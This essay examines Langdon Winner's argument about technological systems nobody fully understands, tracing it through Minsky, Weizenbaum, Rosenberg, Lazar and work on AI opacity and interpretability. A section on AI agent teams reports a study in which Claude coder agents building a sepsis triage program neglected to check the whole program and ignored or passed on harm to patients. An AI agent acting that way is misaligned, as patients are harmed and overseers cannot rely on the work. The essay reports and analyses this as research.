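This seems to contradict the claim that nobody on a carrier can know every task. Both can be true, because the crew and the Navy together know nearly all the technology, although no single sailor or admiral does. The carriers are therefore good evidence against inferring that a system is out of control because no one person understands all of it, the inference Winner made most often. They are much weaker evidence about systems with interactions that nobody anywhere understands.

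The Space Shuttle was a system of that sort. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off its external tank during launch, and they still did not fully understand why. The Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could lead to its loss, some with backups, and at any time more than 3,000 NASA waivers allowed it to fly with possible problems unresolved. But the waivers show that people knew the limits of their understanding. NASA's managers chose to fly anyway, under budget and schedule pressure. Before the Columbia accident, they sent employees a screensaver that counted down to a space station launch.

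People can also limit harm when they can't predict its cause. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without foreseeing every way the ship might sink. Engineers can replace dangerous materials with safer ones or loosen the coupling between parts. None of these measures requires a complete understanding of the system, although they often reduce efficiency.

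Reliable operation does not resolve all of Winner's worry, because he was also concerned with who chooses a system's aims. For example, Navy carriers launched many of the strikes against North Vietnam. Their crews could handle the aircraft very well while the campaign failed to achieve its purpose, and neither the crews nor most American citizens had much say in whether it continued.

### "Luddism as Epistemology"

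In chapter 8, Winner used Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* to discuss remedies. In his reading, Victor Frankenstein's fault was to bring a powerful creature to life and then run away from it without considering its place among people. Winner thought modern societies treat their technology the same way. People want to have a thing without having to think again about how it works.

Winner suggested that technology should have a scale and structure that people without expert training can understand immediately. It should also be easy to change, and designers should prefer whatever makes its users less dependent. The people it affects should help plan it. He made these proposals with unusual hesitation and admitted that they sounded utopian. Existing technologies already take up the space and resources, and nobody knew how to build the alternatives.

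Winner did not point out that a society full of simple, intelligible devices could still be unintelligible as a whole, although by his own account the trouble lies mainly in the connections. His rule would have to apply to networks as well as devices, and people would have to accept smaller or less connected networks. Dulac and colleagues offer some encouragement, since they think simpler and more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. They add that engineers build more complex, tightly coupled designs because these often do more, and do it more efficiently.

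Winner proposed getting the missing knowledge by taking systems apart to learn what they do, a method he called "Luddism as Epistemology". The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Winner did not want machines smashed, and he ruled out anything that would endanger life or safety. A group would agree in advance to give up a technology such as the car, the telephone or television for a time. Its members would record the discomforts and needs that followed, much as a doctor might observe an addict's withdrawal, and then decide whether to take the technology back and on what terms. Reformers could also disconnect important links in the organization of a school, a factory or a public agency. Winner expected chaos and wanted people to study it. His boldest suggestion was to stop repairing some failing systems, including the freeways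 and centralized utilities of sprawling cities, and see what people might build instead.

Winner later described the idea more modestly. In a 2020 interview that Nordmann quotes in *Epistemological Luddism* (2021), Winner spoke of "tiny, modest steps" and said he had asked students to go one week without a technology they depended on and write down what happened. Nordmann considers this experience central to Winner's work because it makes people notice arrangements they usually take for granted. He also saw the COVID-19 pandemic as a vast, unplanned experiment of the same kind.

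The main objection to the method is that its safest experiments teach the least. A student who gives up her phone for a week learns how much she relies on it, but not how the network works. She also learns what it is like to be without a phone when everyone else has one, which is different from living in a society without phones. Disconnecting one part may reveal nothing if another part takes over its work, and in a tightly coupled system it may cause a failure that spreads beyond the experiment. A city that stopped repairing its water supply would learn how much its residents depended on it, but they could fall ill, so Winner's own safety rule would forbid the test.

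## Computer systems and AI that nobody fully understands

Giving up a computer for a week would not show anyone how its programs work. Winner had help on that question from Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated conversation. In the notes to *Autonomous Technology*, Winner thanked Weizenbaum for pointing out a remark by Minsky and referred readers to chapter 9 of Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which is about incomprehensible programs. Weizenbaum later supervised Rosenberg's thesis, which applied Winner's account of manifest complexity to computer systems.

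### Programs without an author

Minsky's remark was a reply to Arthur Samuel, who had programmed a computer to play checkers and had argued that computers do only what people instruct them to do. Minsky accepted this but denied that the programmer must have "full knowledge of (and therefore full responsibility and credit for)" the results. A programmer may set up a program that keeps changing and not understand its limits. Many computer scientists hoped for such programs, which they saw as a sign of progress. Winner pointed out that if the programmer cannot take full credit for brilliant checkers, nobody can hold him fully responsible when a similar program does terrible damage.

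Winner did not challenge Minsky's "therefore," although it is the weakest step in the argument. People blame a man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground, even if he did not know which child it would bite, because he knew it was dangerous. Programmers are likewise responsible for releasing a program they know they cannot predict. Their ignorance excuses them only for harm they had no reason to expect.

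In 1967 Minsky described a more ordinary way to lose track of a program, in a passage that both Weizenbaum and Rosenberg quoted. Several programmers work on one large program, and each makes changes to suit his own examples. The program improves, but none of them understands all of it. Eventually two changes may interact badly, and nobody can repair the damage. Minsky concluded that it makes little sense to say that such a program does only what its programmer told it to, because it has no single programmer. Rosenberg added that many of the people who design a large system leave once it is running, so those who deal with later faults often had no part in the original decisions.

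Some of what people need to know about a system was never in the program. When Bank of America computerized its operations in the late 1960s, the designers found that no complete set of rules governed the bank's work. Employees had been settling unusual transactions informally, case by case. The designers had to write rules for the computer, and Rosenberg recounts that this changed the banking itself, because employees had less room to consider a customer's circumstances. A programmer who later read the code could find the rule behind a refused transaction, but not what an experienced employee would once have done.

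### When trust is justified

For Rosenberg, whether a system is comprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose, as the airline clerks and analysts illustrate. Size matters less. MACSYMA, a very large program for solving calculus problems, was comprehensible to most of its users although they had never looked at its code. They knew what it was supposed to do and could use calculus to check its answers, for example by differentiating an integral to see whether they got the original expression back. Weizenbaum thought that even huge programs could be comprehensible if they were models of "very robust theories". A program that has grown through years of quick repairs has no such theory behind it, so a user who doubts the output has nothing to compare it with.

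Rosenberg wrote that people who depend on such systems cross a threshold "from reliance to unjustified trust". Checking the results by hand is often too expensive. John Kemeny, president of Dartmouth College, observed that a well-paid employee cannot spend a week on what a computer does in minutes. Weizenbaum had warned in 1972 that this dependence would leave people with no basis for challenging "what the machine says", and that no human being would be responsible for it.

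The thesis gives too little weight to a system's track record, which can justify trust in a program as it does in an airliner. But Rosenberg noted that even a small modification to a large system can have unpredictable effects, so each change to a program makes its earlier record weaker evidence of how it will behave.

### Three kinds of incomprehensible system

Winner wrote that the connections in a technological society are "no longer comprehensible to anyone". That phrase can cover quite different situations. The one Winner described most fully is manifest social complexity. In an airline, for example, every part has an expert, but nobody knows how all the parts work together. The knowledge exists, and an investigator can often gather as much of it as a particular problem requires.

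A cash machine is opaque to its users, but the engineers who designed it can explain it or publish the design for other engineers to examine. Winner described this kind of opacity too, as part of concealed electronic complexity. The patched programs that Minsky described in 1967 are harder to explain, but each change once made sense to somebody, and a patient reader might still work out the reasons.

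Even the developers of a trained AI model cannot fully explain how it works. They write a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs come closer to what they want, but nobody chooses the individual numbers. Developers can inspect every parameter and repeat every calculation without learning why the model answers one question well and the next badly. The philosopher Seth Lazar discusses this problem in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). Language models trained only to predict missing or following pieces of text turned out to be able to translate and play chess. Lazar writes of the training process, "We don't know why it works—we just know that it does", though he grants that researchers have made advances in explaining networks from the inside.

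Winner knew from Minsky that programs nobody fully understands were possible, but his explanation of ignorance does not cover them. He blamed specialization, which leaves each person without knowledge that other people have. His definition of relative ignorance counts only available knowledge, so it leaves out whatever nobody knows about a model. Winner answered Hobbes's claim that makers know their work by pointing out that millions of people built modern systems in pieces. A trained model is a different kind of counterexample, because even someone who trained it alone, with complete control over the data and the code, would not know it in the way Hobbes expected.

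AI products usually combine several kinds of opacity, which Lazar separates into secrecy, complexity and the inscrutability of the trained model. COMPAS, an algorithm that informs decisions on pre-trial detention in the United States, is opaque partly because its owner keeps it secret, an obstacle that publication would remove. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 100-page technical paper and a 60-page account of risks, but withheld the number of parameters and the training data. Even with full disclosure, an odd answer might come from the data, from any of several rounds of training, or from the filters and other software around the model. An outsider would need several specialists to find the source, and they might trace the answer to the trained model but be unable to explain it further.

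### What citizens and users need

Lazar defines an explanation as information that lets a particular audience reach a justified understanding, which depends on what that audience wants to do and can follow. This agrees with Rosenberg, but Lazar also asks who is owed an explanation, and begins with who holds power. The head of the company that owns COMPAS can influence detention decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. In the past, a person could have had that much influence only through legislatures and courts. Lazar argues that people who govern others in this way owe an explanation to the whole political community, including members not affected by any decision. Reasonably competent citizens must be able to tell whether those in power are governing them legitimately and with proper authority.

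Lazar answers the objection that people need only access to technology better than Winner does. On his account, citizens need understanding to judge the people who already have power. To judge a risk score, they would want to know who decided to use it, what it predicts, how often it is wrong, and how a defendant can contest it. Officials can explain all of that without examining the model's parameters, which would be of little use to citizens anyway. But officials cannot always explain why the model gave a particular defendant a high score, which may be what that defendant most needs to know.

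In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people with good judgment and some basic knowledge of an opaque system can use it responsibly without understanding how it works. They imagine a program that wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. A security officer looks at the video, sees no weapon, and does nothing. If the same program controlled an autonomous weapon, the weapon might fire before anyone could intervene.

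The officer's judgment helps because the video is evidence that does not depend on the program. The operators of Winner's electronic battlefield had no such evidence, so better judgment would not have helped them. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that a human supervisor may be too slow to intervene, or too inclined to believe the machine. They also argue that human judgment is special because nobody can reduce it to rules, and that programmers would probably have put it into the machines if they could. That argument works against programs that people write line by line, but it is much weaker against trained models, which people use largely because they can do things nobody knows how to write rules for.

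### Responsibility in a team of AI agents

AI agents can also reproduce the older problem of a system that nobody looks after as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder. In the basic version, the coders could not message one another.

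One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 and nobody else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how many cases to miss to save money.

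Srinivasan and colleagues ran each version about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and only about five points and one point for the two less capable models. The researchers then had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients, and tried to fix it. These three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap, which averaged 24 points across the five models. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole program, and when they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to others. The researchers call this pattern diffusion of responsibility.

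The 84 percent comes from a statistical association, and the model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence. The effect of reorganizing the teams is stronger evidence. When one coder was responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file, the share of cases caught rose by 26 points on average, and by 32 when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap.

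The evidence for this explanation was weaker in a second task, a program that recommends news articles. In that task, the teams' safety scores were only three points lower with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points lower with the other models. The three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for just one model. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

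The sepsis teams resemble the large organizations in which, according to Winner, everyone has an excuse, but the teams are evidence against complexity as the cause. A single agent running on the same model could handle the whole task, so the task was not too complicated to understand. The manager had divided the work without making any coder responsible for the result.

The researchers learned this from the agents' transcripts and test results, without explaining how the models work internally. That was enough for their purpose, as Rosenberg's definition would allow. But this approach works only as long as the transcripts accurately show what the agents are doing.

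### AI as the tool Winner did not find

Artificial intelligence was one of the tools Winner surveyed and found inadequate. It has since become far more powerful and now solves major open problems in mathematics.

But an AI can solve a problem without helping people understand it. It may find a correct proof that nobody can yet explain, and if such results arrive faster than people can learn them, they add to relative ignorance.

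People can still have good reason to believe such results. Rosenberg worried that a complicated program for verifying other programs would only become "an additional layer of incomprehensibility". Modern proof checkers largely avoid this by testing each step of a proof against a small set of fixed rules, so mathematicians need not trust the AI that found the proof. They must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant, a difficulty Rosenberg also saw. A checked proof is therefore much like an answer from MACSYMA, which a user can trust without following how the program reached it. But few questions about how to run an airline or a city have answers that anyone can prove.

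AI may come closer to what Winner wanted when people use it to explain things. Someone can ask a language model how an airline's maintenance schedule affects its bookings, and keep asking until the answer makes sense. Unlike general systems theory, a model can deal with the particular airline if it has the relevant records. This reduces the time and effort that, in Winner's view, kept people from learning about other fields, though they still don't have time to learn every field. They also need a way to check the explanations because, as Lazar points out, a feeling of understanding is not enough. People who cannot check an explanation have to trust it, much as Winner's citizens trusted specialists.

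### What interpretability could change

Interpretability researchers try to explain models from the inside, often by looking for parts of a network that do a recognizable job. Their success depends partly on whether networks divide into blocks in the way that Simon described. If the parts interact strongly everywhere, a complete explanation might be as hard to follow as the model itself. Wood and Rebera call large models opaque "in principle" as well as in practice, but one of their reasons is that people may not yet know the necessary mathematics, which researchers may still discover. Lack of time could be a more lasting obstacle, because developers sometimes retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished examining the previous version.

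Success would let the people who build and inspect these systems look for the cause of a fault instead of retraining the model and hoping that the fault disappears. Officials might also be able to tell a defendant the actual reason for a high score. But most people would still depend on specialists, as they do with the cash machine, which its engineers understand but its users do not. The model's owner could also keep the explanation secret.

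Rosenberg objected to a similar hope in 1980. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, had said that the text of a program completely defines the system. Rosenberg replied that a system also includes the people who choose it, maintain it and depend on it, and their beliefs about what it is good for. For example, schools might bring in computers to make up for a shortage of teachers when their deeper problem was a failure to motivate students. Someone could understand every line of the teaching program without discovering that problem.
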